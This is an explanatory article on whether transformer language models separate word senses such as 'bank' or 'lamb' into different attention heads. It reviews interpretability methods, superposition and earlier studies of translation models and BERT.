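# Do larger language models separate word senses into different attention heads?

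## Word senses, attention heads and what separation would mean

Many English words have several meanings, and a language model has to use the surrounding text to determine which one applies. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) uses the pair "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" to study how models do this. "Lamb" means the meat in the first sentence and the animal in the second. In both cases, the model starts by looking up "lamb" in a table and getting the same vector, a fixed list of numbers. To continue the two sentences sensibly, it has to make those identical vectors differ, and it can only use the word "marinated" or "friendly" to do so. A context word that settles the sense in this way is called the disambiguating cue.

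Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, which use units called attention heads to bring in context. A model has from a couple of dozen to several thousand heads, and each copies information from some positions in the text to others. The question is whether models divide word senses among these heads, so that one head handles lamb the food and another lamb the animal, and whether the division gets sharper as models grow. If each sense had its own head, an engineer could tell which sense a model was using by checking which head was active, and could remove a sense by switching off its head. Otherwise, switching off a head would also damage meanings the engineer wanted to keep.

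### Ambiguous words

A word sense is one of a word's meanings, whether or not those meanings are related. "Bank" is a case of homonymy because it has two unrelated meanings, a lender and the edge of a river, that share a spelling and a sound. When the meanings are related, as with "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat, the word is polysemous. Grindrod (2024) notes in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that "chicken" and "rabbit" follow the same pattern. "Book" has a similar split between the physical object and the story in it.

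Most English words have multiple meanings or senses, according to *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* (DeLong, Trott and Kutas, 2022). Rivière and Trott cite an estimate that about 80% of English words are polysemous and a smaller share are homonyms. Any such figure depends on how finely one divides senses. Grindrod reports that many theorists think nobody can count the senses of a polysemous word at all, because speakers keep producing new ones. This view is a problem for the idea of one head per sense, which assumes a list of senses, but less of a problem for a looser version in which a head serves a whole class of senses, such as foods.

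Transformers don't initially treat homonyms differently from other words. Grindrod looked up the words whose fixed vectors are closest to that of "rock" in BERT, an early transformer from Google. "Stone" had a similarity of 0.46, "pop" 0.37, and "punk" and "boulder" both 0.34. The vector for "rock" therefore lies between its geological and musical senses, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to move it toward one of them.

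### Inside a transformer layer

Many later papers describe that movement using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as the token's fixed vector, which in many models is combined with information about the token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Because these components only add to the stream, what one adds stays there unless a later one adds its negative.

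In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a single head adds the following to the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV},\qquad a_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $X$ stacks those vectors for all positions up to *i*, and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions the head works in, often 64 or 128 and far fewer than the stream has. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Training sets both matrices. $W_{QK}$, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head writes once it has attended there.

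Consider a hypothetical head processing "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb", with each word counted as one token. The QK circuit scores "lamb" against every word so far, including itself. If the scores for "She", "liked", "the", "marinated" and "lamb" are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 1, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.04, 0.04, 0.10, 0.73 and 0.10. The head therefore takes mostly the vector at "marinated", passes it through the OV circuit, and adds the result to the stream at "lamb", which now contains some information about cooking.

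If "friendly" replaces "marinated" and also scores 3, the attention weights stay the same, but the head's output changes because the vector it reads is different. The same head, with the same attention pattern, has therefore helped to settle both senses of "lamb". An attention map of this head would show a strong link from the ambiguous word to its cue, but no preference for either meaning, because the head has none.

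The condition $j\le i$ in the formula means that a head can only use the current and earlier positions. This holds for GPT-style models, the kind behind most chatbots, but not for BERT, which uses context from both directions. In a GPT-style model, the "bleated" in "the lamb bleated" cannot change the vector at "lamb", because it comes later. The model can only combine the two words at a position after "lamb". For this reason, Rivière and Trott used only nouns that come after the cue.

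The MLP has no access to other positions. It multiplies the stream at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to get a set of neuron activations, multiplies those by another matrix and adds the result back. But once a head has moved information about "marinated" to the position of "lamb", the MLP can combine the two into something closer to "meat". Heads may therefore only move the information, while the MLPs form the senses. In that case, the heads would be the wrong place to search for them.

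### Ways of testing what a head does

Attention weights are the easiest to inspect because they form a map from word to word. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats these maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to confirm by intervening in the model.

Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. A large drop in performance shows that the model relied on the component, but a small drop is harder to interpret because other components sometimes compensate.

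Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes to match the first input. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) did this for words such as "bank" in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They swapped the whole residual stream at a given layer, so their results are evidence about how deep in the model the distinction between senses matters, not about which heads produce it.

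A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors, for example to tell from the vector at "lamb" whether the word refers to meat. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain this information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each a direction in the activation space. It draws these features from a dictionary that has more features than the activation has dimensions, by a wide margin. Training penalises using many features at once, in the hope that each will have one recognisable meaning.

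### Polysemous words and polysemantic components

The terms "polysemous" and "polysemantic" are easily confused. "Polysemous" describes a word, while "polysemantic" describes part of a model, such as a neuron or a head, that has several unrelated functions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) make this distinction explicitly in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. A head that copies surnames in one text and tracks brackets in another is polysemantic, even though neither function involves ambiguous words. A head that only fetched cues for polysemous words would be monosemantic.

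Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse because the two can overlap. Minegishi and colleagues use the example of "space", which can mean the place where astronauts walk or the gap between someone's teeth. One could describe a neuron that fires on both senses as polysemantic, because it responds to two meanings, or as a detector of the written form "space", which is a single function. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher has to test the same word with different meanings and different words with the same meaning.

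One common explanation for why a component has several functions is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has components and spreads each feature over several of them. SAEs are designed to undo this, and they partly succeed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the 80 most active units for each of a range of concepts and finds that concepts overlap less in SAEs than in the original model, but still overlap somewhat, so a feature that responds to meat may respond to other things too.

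### Three readings of the question

"Senses separate into heads" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

On the cue-fetching reading, some heads attend from an ambiguous word to its disambiguating cue, whatever the sense. The invented head above is one of these cue-attending heads. To support this reading, a head should put high weight on the cue across many words and both senses of each, and ablating it should make the model worse at telling those senses apart. But in "marinated lamb" the cue comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the preceding token would produce the same pattern regardless of meaning. A fair test has to move the cue, as in "friendly sort of lamb", or change its part of speech. Rivière and Trott did both in two small Pythia models, and some heads in the larger one passed.

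They leave open whether such heads respond specifically to ambiguous words. Unlike "lamb", "pork" has no animal sense to rule out, so a head that attends to "marinated" as strongly from "pork" as from "lamb" is probably joining nouns to their modifiers, with disambiguation as a by-product. Grindrod suggests that some heads might, in theory, focus on resolving homonyms. Such a head would have to attend to "marinated" less strongly from "pork" than from "lamb".

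The dedicated-head reading is the much stronger claim that different heads, called sense-dedicated heads, serve different senses or classes of senses. In the worked example, a meat head might give "marinated" a weight of 0.73 and "friendly" a weight of 0.05, or it might attend to both equally but write almost nothing after "friendly". Because the selectivity could be in either circuit, attention maps alone cannot rule out a sense-dedicated head. The most convincing evidence would be that ablating one head makes the model lose lamb as meat but keep lamb as an animal, while ablating another has the reverse effect. As a second check, patching only the meat head's output from the "marinated" run into the "friendly" run should push the model's predictions towards dinner.

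Even that would not show that the head responds to the sense, because it might be reacting to the word "marinated". It should behave the same way with "roast lamb" and "grilled lamb", and if the claim is about a class of senses, also with "chicken". The head should also respond to the sense rather than the topic. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads that contribute only on certain subjects, and a head for cookery texts would be hard to tell from a head for food senses without a test such as a sentence about a live lamb in a kitchen. Testing the claim that larger models divide senses more sharply then requires the same measurements in models of different sizes.

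On the distributed reading, the senses lie along separate directions in the attention output, but those directions do not line up with individual heads. A toy case shows how this can happen. Let *s* be +1 when "lamb" means meat and −1 when it means the animal, and let *t* be +1 for a sentence in the past tense and −1 for the present. Suppose one head writes *s* + *t* and another writes *s* − *t*. Each head alone gives 0 in two of the four possible cases, and the sense cannot be recovered from a 0. When the layer adds the two outputs, the tense cancels and the sum, 2*s*, identifies the sense in all four cases. Inspecting the heads one at a time would therefore not reveal a head dedicated to the meat sense.

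A probe or an SAE would support this reading if it separated the senses cleanly in the combined attention output but much less well in the output of any single head. Several heads should also contribute to the sense direction, and those same heads should contribute to many other features. *ICA Lens* (2026) gives a small example of senses as mixtures, though in the residual stream rather than the attention output. It follows four uses of "bank" in one short paragraph, two financial and two about a river, and splits the vector for each into statistically independent components. The four uses start from a shared lexical state and separate across the layers into different mixtures of lexical, syntactic, semantic and positional components. The later layers include components related to finance and companies.

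Finding heads that fetch cues doesn't show whether a model separates senses into dedicated heads or represents them as distributed directions, because cue fetching is compatible with both. Several heads might bring information from "marinated" to "lamb", with the meat direction appearing only in the sum of their outputs, or each head might fetch cues for only one class of senses. An engineer could edit a meaning by switching off a head only if the heads were dedicated.

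## What the design of attention allows

The architecture of a transformer neither forces heads to divide word senses among themselves nor stops them from doing so. The reason lies in how an attention layer combines its heads. Standard descriptions place the results of all *H* heads side by side in one long vector and multiply that vector by an output matrix, $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum:

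$$\left[r_i^{1},\dots,r_i^{H}\right]W_O=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i^{h}\,W_O^{h},\qquad r_i^{h}=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{h}\,x_j W_V^{h}$$

Here $r_i^h$ is the result of head *h* at position *i*. It is a weighted average of the vectors the head attends to, after the value matrix $W_V^h$ has reduced each one to the head's smaller number of dimensions. Substituting the second expression into the first, and writing $W_{OV}^h$ for $W_V^hW_O^h$, gives the output of the whole layer:

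$$\text{attn}_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{h}\,x_j\,W_{OV}^{h}$$

At "lamb", the layer therefore adds one term for every combination of a head and a word so far.

The MLP and all later layers read the residual stream only after the heads' outputs have been added to it, and the stream doesn't record which head contributed what. Later components can respond differently to two contributions that point in different directions, but a single head can write in many directions. Training improves the model's predictions, which depend on the sum of the heads' outputs. If the layer adds the right vector after "marinated" and the right one after "friendly", the predictions are equally good whether one head produces both vectors or two heads produce one each.

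### One head or two for "bank"

For example, suppose that, in two coordinates of the stream, the vector is (1, 0) at "loan", (0, 1) at "river" and (0, 0) at every other word. In the output, the first coordinate represents the financial sense of "bank" and the second represents the riverside sense. The two directions are orthogonal, so later layers can read either sense without interference from the other.

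In the first version, one head attends from "bank" to whichever cue is present, and its OV matrix copies both coordinates. In the second version, heads A and B have that same attention pattern, but A copies only the first coordinate and B only the second:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{one head}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{head A}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{head B}}$$

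| Attention from "bank" | One head writes | Heads A and B write |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to "loan" | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) + (0, 0) = (0.8, 0) |
| 0.8 to "river" | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) + (0, 0.8) = (0, 0.8) |
| 0.3 to "loan", 0.5 to "river" | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.3, 0) + (0, 0.5) = (0.3, 0.5) |

The sums are equal in every row, so later layers receive the same input in both cases. An engineer could still tell the cases apart by switching off heads. Switching off head A removes the financial sense and leaves the riverside one, while switching off the single head removes both.

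Heads can also split the job in other ways. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a general identity in which one head equals two heads with the same attention pattern, one with a share α of the OV matrix and the other with 1 − α. If α is one half, each head would write (0.4, 0) after "loan" and (0, 0.4) after "river". The layer would then have two heads for "bank", but neither would be dedicated to a sense.

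All these splits rely on heads with identical attention patterns, which trained models are unlikely to have. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves that if the QK matrices in a layer all differ, the heads' outputs can cancel to zero on every input only if every OV matrix is zero. It also proves that if, in addition, the matrices have full rank, meaning that they use all their available dimensions, two layers that compute the same function must contain the same heads, apart from their order and internal changes that cancel out. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) extends the result to rotary position encodings, a widely used way of representing word order.

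The theorem implies that no head can be replaced, but not that each head handles a particular sense. The single "bank" head could serve both senses and still satisfy the theorem if the other heads in its layer had different attention patterns. The theorem also concerns exact agreement on every possible input. Models are trained only to predict text well, and quite different ways of dividing the work among heads might achieve that about equally well.

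### Reasons for heads to specialise

Separate heads do have an advantage, because each has its own QK circuit and softmax. A single head that fetched both the cue for "bank" and the subject of the sentence would have to split its total attention weight of 1 between them. Giving each 0.5 would halve both contributions and blend them. Two heads could each give their own target a weight near 1. But this is a reason to separate jobs that come up at the same time. "Loan" and "river" seldom both occur before the same "bank", so one head can usually handle whichever appears.

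A second limit is that the OV circuit has no access to the word the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

A head that attends equally from "bank" and from "mouth" to "river" adds the same vector at both words. That vector can represent something like "to do with rivers", which an MLP can combine with the word itself, but it cannot represent "edge of a river" at "bank" and "where a river meets the sea" at "mouth". Heads might therefore specialise more naturally in kinds of cue than in senses of individual words.

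Whether one head can attend to the cues for both senses also depends on how the cues' vectors are arranged. For a fixed word such as "bank", a head's score for each context word is a linear function of the context word's vector. One head can score both "loan" and "river" highly if their vectors share a component or point along separate axes. If the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, raising one word's score lowers the other's, so a separate head for each works better.

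Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a model with both features. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also carries a signal, and the heads have to retrieve that vector. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips at random from one sequence to the next. In the "bank" example, the constant part would mark a word as a cue and the sign would indicate which sense of "bank" is meant.

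The heads first learn the constant part together, and later move apart along the direction that flips. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of 10,000 dimensions, the first stage began at about 1 and the second at about 10 in the theory's units of time. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, *D*, for the first stage and to *D* log *D* for the second. Heads that attend to cues of any sense could therefore appear before heads that prefer one sense. However, the model is much simpler than a transformer layer. It averages the heads' outputs and, in its basic form, has no learned OV matrices.

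Other theoretical work finds a benefit in dividing tasks among heads. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied a model that has to solve several linear regression problems from examples in its input. They proved that each head comes to focus on one problem, and that several heads predict more accurately than one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading a fixed number of key dimensions over several heads helps by reducing interference between the relations they store, until each head has too few dimensions to work well.

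In these models, the researchers decide in advance what counts as a separate task or signal. The theory does not establish that a language model would treat the two senses of "bank" as separate tasks, since finding the context that indicates the sense could be the same task for both. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) examines specialisation in BERT-style models by syntactic relation, such as that between a verb and its object, and the same relation can occur with different senses of a word.

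### More senses than heads

There are too few attention heads for every word sense to have its own. Version 3.0 of WordNet, a large database of English word senses, contains 206,941 pairings of a word with a sense, according to its statistics page, *wnstats*. Most of the words have only one sense and need no disambiguation. The other 26,896 words have 79,450 senses between them.

Pythia-14M has 24 heads, in 6 layers of 4, and Pythia-410M has 384, in 24 layers of 16. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, has 5,120, in 80 layers of 64. It has 5,000 times as many parameters as Pythia-14M but only about 213 times as many heads. Even if every head handled only ambiguous words, each would have to cover about 3,300 senses in Pythia-14M, 207 in Pythia-410M and 16 in Llama-3.1-70B.

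A model may not need a head for the most common sense of a word, since it could use that sense by default unless the context suggests another. Removing one sense per word leaves 52,554 senses, still about ten per head in Llama-3.1-70B. WordNet also includes rare senses that a model could ignore with little effect on its predictions. But heads also have other functions. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 were mainly copying tokens.

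Combinations of heads would be enough to distinguish every ambiguous sense in WordNet. Seventeen heads that are each either active or inactive have 131,072 possible patterns, more than the number of such senses. But each head would then be active for thousands of unrelated senses, so no head would be dedicated to any one sense.

The number of heads leaves room for some to handle broad classes. If each class of sense, such as foods, animals or places, had its own head, a few dozen classes would fit easily into Pythia-410M but not into Pythia-14M. Heads could also handle classes of cue. For example, a head that responds to words about water could help with "bank", "mouth", "bed" and "current", and the MLPs could determine which sense of each word the cue implies.

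### Several functions in one head

The single "bank" head also illustrates why a head can do several things without confusing later layers. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tool for studying heads, makes this point by comparing heads with MLP neurons. A neuron writes a fixed vector multiplied by the strength of its activation, so its output always lies along one line. A head's OV matrix has high rank, so the head can write in many independent directions.

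Suppose a neuron fires at 0.8 for both senses of "bank". It adds the same vector each time, so later layers need another neuron to tell the senses apart. Because the meanings are then spread over several neurons, this is superposition by definition. A single attention head can instead add (0.8, 0) for one sense and (0, 0.8) for the other, so its output alone is enough to distinguish them. A head with unrelated functions can also write each to its own direction, so it can be polysemantic without being in superposition.

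The claim about neurons has an exception. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", with no other neuron active to distinguish them. The model used the difference in strength to predict suitable words in both cases. This is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers used a one-layer model, trained it to keep few neurons active, and prevented the stream from bypassing the MLP.

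Heads can also be polysemantic with superposition. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three apparently unrelated behaviours but have not established whether superposition is involved. A researcher could find all the word senses a head handles by separating the directions in its output, unless there is superposition, in which case part of the information would be in other heads.

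### One function spread over several heads

In attention superposition, a layer carries out more attention functions than it has heads. It spreads each function over several heads, and each head contributes to several functions. A head can write in many directions but has only one set of attention weights at any position, so attention patterns are more likely to be in short supply than output directions.

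Anthropic produced superposition in a toy model that had to reproduce five attention functions with only two heads. Each function became a mixture of the two heads, and so a direction in a two-dimensional space. Five such directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the functions interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm if they are rarely active together. The researchers tended to see superposition only when most entries in the OV matrices were zero.

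An earlier toy model gave less clear results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer transformers that had to learn several patterns sharing a first token, where the correct prediction depended on both that token and the current one. "River … bank" and "river … mouth" would be two such patterns. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

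Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) then reports that two heads can solve a large number of these patterns exactly. Applied to "bank", this solution has the first head always attend to "bank" itself and push the prediction towards the riverside sense. If "river" has occurred, the second head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to "bank" and cancels the first head's output. The researchers were no longer sure that superposition was the right description. The trained models did not learn this solution, but instead divided the patterns between the two heads.

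The exact solution shows that an attention map could be misleading. The second head attends strongly from "bank" to its cue when the cue is present, but writes output only when the cue is absent. Removing this head would make the model treat every "bank" as a riverside.

Evidence from real language models is mixed. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition. When an attention layer was approximated with learned features, matching the same accuracy usually took two to four times as many active features if each was tied to one head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke the attention layers of Pythia-160M into simpler units and found that about half of these units drew mainly on one original head, a quarter on two and the rest on three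 or more.

Both results suggest that functions are often spread over heads, but this doesn't establish superposition. The "bank" output would also be spread if two heads each wrote half of it and did nothing else. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would want to see a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together.

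### What ablation and probing would show

A model could therefore arrange the senses of a word in four ways. Each head could handle one sense, or one head could handle several senses in different directions. Several heads could do the same job, or the senses could be in superposition across heads. Real models may mix these arrangements. Sagitova and colleagues give a reason to expect some redundancy. In their model, surplus heads persist after training and keep adding noise, because an ordinary softmax forces each head to attend to something.

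A probe on the layer's summed output could separate the senses in all four cases, so its success would not show which case holds. Probing single heads can help, but only if the word has more than two senses. In the "bank" example, head A writes (0.8, 0) after "loan" and (0, 0) after "river". A probe can separate these perfectly, just as it can with the single shared head. A third sense, such as the tilt of an aircraft in a turn, would reveal the difference, because head A would write nothing for either the riverside or the aircraft. A probe on head A could not tell those two senses apart, while a shared head could give each its own direction.

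Ablation can mislead in a similar way. If a model reads "bank" as financial by default, removing a head that both senses share would mainly damage the riverside sense, because the model would still get the financial sense right by default. The head would then look specific to the riverside sense. Finding a second head whose removal mainly damages the financial sense would rule this out. The table gives the expected results for a word with at least three senses, after accounting for such defaults.

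| Arrangement | Ablating one head | Probing one head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-dedicated | The model loses one sense and keeps the others; another head has the opposite effect | Separates the head's own sense from the rest, but not the other senses from each other |
| Shared | The model loses several senses together | Separates all the senses the head serves |
| Redundant | Little changes until the researcher also removes the other heads that do the job | Separates the same senses in each of several heads |
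| In superposition | Several senses and unrelated functions get somewhat worse | Separates the senses poorly; combining the right heads works much better |

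## Early studies of where attention goes: translation models and BERT

Researchers first studied attention to ambiguous words in translation systems, because a translation shows which sense the system used. The German noun "Schlange" can mean a snake or a line of people. A system that translates it as "snake" in a sentence about a supermarket checkout has used the wrong sense.

A transformer that translates German into English has an encoder, which reads the German sentence and produces a vector for each token, and a decoder, which then writes the English sentence one token at a time. In the encoder's self-attention, German tokens attend to one another in both directions. In the decoder's self-attention, each English position attends to the English written so far, as in a GPT-style model. The decoder also has encoder-decoder attention, through which each English position attends to the encoder's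 final German vectors.

### Attention to the ambiguous noun

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied encoder-decoder attention. They expected the decoder to attend more to the surrounding German words when it translated an ambiguous noun, since those words contain the cue to its sense. Their test set, ContraWSD, has about 7,200 cases covering 84 senses of German nouns. Their transformer, with eight layers of eight heads, translated 82% of the ambiguous nouns correctly, compared with 76% for an older recurrent network.

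They recorded how much attention each German word received when the decoder wrote its translation. Contrary to what they had expected, ambiguous nouns received more attention than average. In the transformer, their average weight was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for all nouns and 0.57 for all tokens, excluding words that the system had split into pieces. Translations were also more often correct when the noun received more attention, partly because the system tended not to translate nouns that received very little.

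Tang and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoder attention is not the main way these systems use context to determine a word's sense. They suggested that the encoder had already determined it. If the vector at "Schlange" already represents a line of people when it reaches the decoder, attending to "supermarket" as well would add little.

However, they took the highest weight that any of the eight heads in each layer gave to the noun, then averaged over layers, so their figures don't describe a typical head. A value of 0.74 means that at least one head usually attended strongly to the noun, while the other seven could have attended to anything. If one head gave "Schlange" 0.9 and another gave "supermarket" 0.9, both words would score 0.9.

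In one of the study's examples, the transformer translated "Stelle", which can mean a job or a location, as "job". Heads in the last layer also attended to two cues, the German words for "guarantees" and "people". The study therefore leaves open whether some decoder heads attend to cues.

### Context enters in the encoder

A year later, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) tested the suggestion about the encoder in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to judge whether the vector of an ambiguous German noun matched the vector of a possible English translation. With the noun's fixed vector, which is the same in every sentence, the classifier could at best learn which sense was most common, and it was right 63.2% of the time. With the vector from the top layer of the transformer's encoder, accuracy rose to 97.2%. With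 the decoder's vector it was 98.3%, so the decoder added little.

Accuracy rose from layer to layer, but most of the gain came from the first layer. This contradicted earlier work by Rebecca Marvin and Philipp Koehn, who had found higher encoder layers no better than lower ones. Tang and colleagues, who trained on about 40,000 examples, point out that Marvin and Koehn had only 426.

The 97% may overstate how well the probe would do on new sentences. Each sentence supplied about seven examples, one for each possible translation, and the researchers appear to have split the examples randomly between training and testing. If so, nearly every test sentence would also have appeared in the training data, paired with other translations.

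Tang and colleagues also measured the encoder's self-attention. In the first layer, 87% of ambiguous nouns had their highest attention weight on themselves. From the second layer on, the weight on the noun itself dropped sharply, and most attention went to other words. Ambiguous nouns also had less weight on themselves than nouns in general, and so more on their context.

To find out whether that attention was spread thinly or concentrated on a few words, they computed its entropy:

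$$E=-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on word *j*. An even split between two words gives an entropy of 0.69, and an even split among ten gives 2.30. From the second layer on, ambiguous nouns had lower entropy than nouns in general, which suggests that they attended to a few specific words.

The two studies' findings on whether ambiguous nouns lead to more attention to context need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. The 2018 study measured attention from English words to German ones, after the encoder had finished. The 2019 study measured attention among the German words while the encoder was still building their vectors. The encoder can add information about "supermarket" to the vector at "Schlange", and the decoder can then get the information needed for translation from that one vector.

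In the 2019 results, the encoder's attention also differed, on average, between ambiguous nouns and nouns in general. But the two groups may also differ in how common the nouns are or what sentences they appear in. A stricter test would put an ambiguous noun such as "lamb" and an unambiguous one such as "pork" into the same sentence.

Neither study can show whether different heads serve different senses. In 2019, Tang and colleagues averaged the weights over all the heads in a layer. In a layer with two heads, if both give the cue for "bank" a weight of 0.5, whether the cue is "loan" or "river", the average is 0.5 for each cue. The average is also 0.5 for each cue if one head gives "loan" 0.9 and "river" 0.1 and the other does the reverse. In 2018, they used the maximum instead. In the second case it would be 0.9 for both cues, and nobody could tell from it that a different head produced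 the 0.9 each time.

### Translation with one learned head per layer

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, came closer to testing individual heads. They trained German-English systems in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had a fixed attention pattern, such as always attending to the previous word. Only the eighth head could learn where to attend.

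These systems told word senses apart about as well as ordinary systems did. The table gives their accuracy on ContraWSD, where the task was to score the correct translation above wrong ones. All the systems had six encoder layers.

| Encoder heads | One decoder layer | Six decoder layers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 79.3% | 83.4% |
| Seven fixed, learned head disabled | 76.1% | 81.6% |

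An encoder can therefore handle dozens of senses without a separate attention pattern for each, using only six heads that learn where to attend, one in each layer. The seven fixed heads in each layer could still learn what information to pass on, and the decoder's heads could learn both that and where to attend, so some sense-specific behaviour could have developed in either group.

The drop after disabling the learned head is weak evidence for Raganato and colleagues' view that this head specialises in extracting meaning. The head may be useful for many things, since disabling it also made translations worse in general, especially with a one-layer decoder. The researchers did not report how disabling any of the fixed heads affected disambiguation. Most of the disambiguation accuracy also remained without the learned head, perhaps because a cue is often close enough to the noun for a fixed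 attention pattern to cover it.

### What researchers found in BERT's heads

BERT has only an encoder, and its standard version has 144 attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined these heads one at a time. They treated each head as a rule that links a word to the other word it attends to most, and compared these links with grammatical relations that people had marked in newspaper sentences.

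No head did well on all grammatical relations, but some did well on a single one. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while a rule that always picks the word two places to the left was right 40.0% of the time. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. A third linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it 65% of the time, close to the 69% achieved by a hand-written system.

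The direct-object relation is one of the two that matter for ambiguous nouns. The direct-object head would normally attend from "lamb" to "roasted" in "She roasted the lamb", and from "lamb" to "stroked" in "She stroked the lamb". It would therefore act as a cue-attending head for both senses, although Clark and colleagues did not test it on ambiguous words.

For adjectives, the best head attended in the wrong direction, from the adjective to the noun. In "friendly lamb", it would bring information about "lamb" to "friendly" but would not directly help interpret "lamb". Its accuracy was 75.6%, not far above the 68.3% from always picking the next word.

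Reviews of this work do not report any heads for word senses. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) covered more than 150 studies of BERT. The head functions it lists include grammatical relations, links between mentions of the same thing, the scope of negation, and some semantic and commonsense relations between words. It does report evidence of word senses in BERT, but in the vectors its layers produce, where a word's uses cluster by sense.

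*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) lists several further roles for attention heads, such as attending to question marks or joining the pieces of a split word, but none involving word senses. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found heads in translation encoders that attend to neighbouring words, grammatically related words and rare words.

This absence is weak evidence against sense-dedicated heads, because the usual method, inspecting attention maps, was unlikely to find them. Researchers can check an attention map against grammatical relations because both link one word to another, but a sense belongs to a single word. A head's preference for one sense may also lie in its OV circuit, which the map doesn't show. Rivière and Trott wrote in 2025 that little work had used ambiguity to study how heads specialise.

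Giving each head a single label can also mislead. Pande and colleagues assigned a role to a head only if a statistical test showed that it gave the relevant words more than three times its average attention. Many heads had several roles, and on average 71% of the grammatical heads also qualified as heads that attend to nearby words. Some heads had average scores high enough to qualify but failed the test because a few sentences with very high scores had raised the average.

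It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, left BERT out of their survey and described many of that period's conclusions as outdated. More recent studies of translation by large language models find specialised heads, but classify them by other functions. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) separates heads by whether they attend to the source text, to words indicating the translation task, or evenly across the context. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found one small set of heads for producing the right language and another for preserving the meaning of the whole sentence.

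### Attending without influencing

Even a clear attention pattern may have little effect on what a model does. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues calculated how sensitive BERT's predictions were to each attention weight and found that changing the attention to this token made little difference. They suggested that heads attend to it when their usual function does not apply. Rogers and colleagues cite work showing that the separator looks less important once researchers account for the size of the vector a head copies from it.

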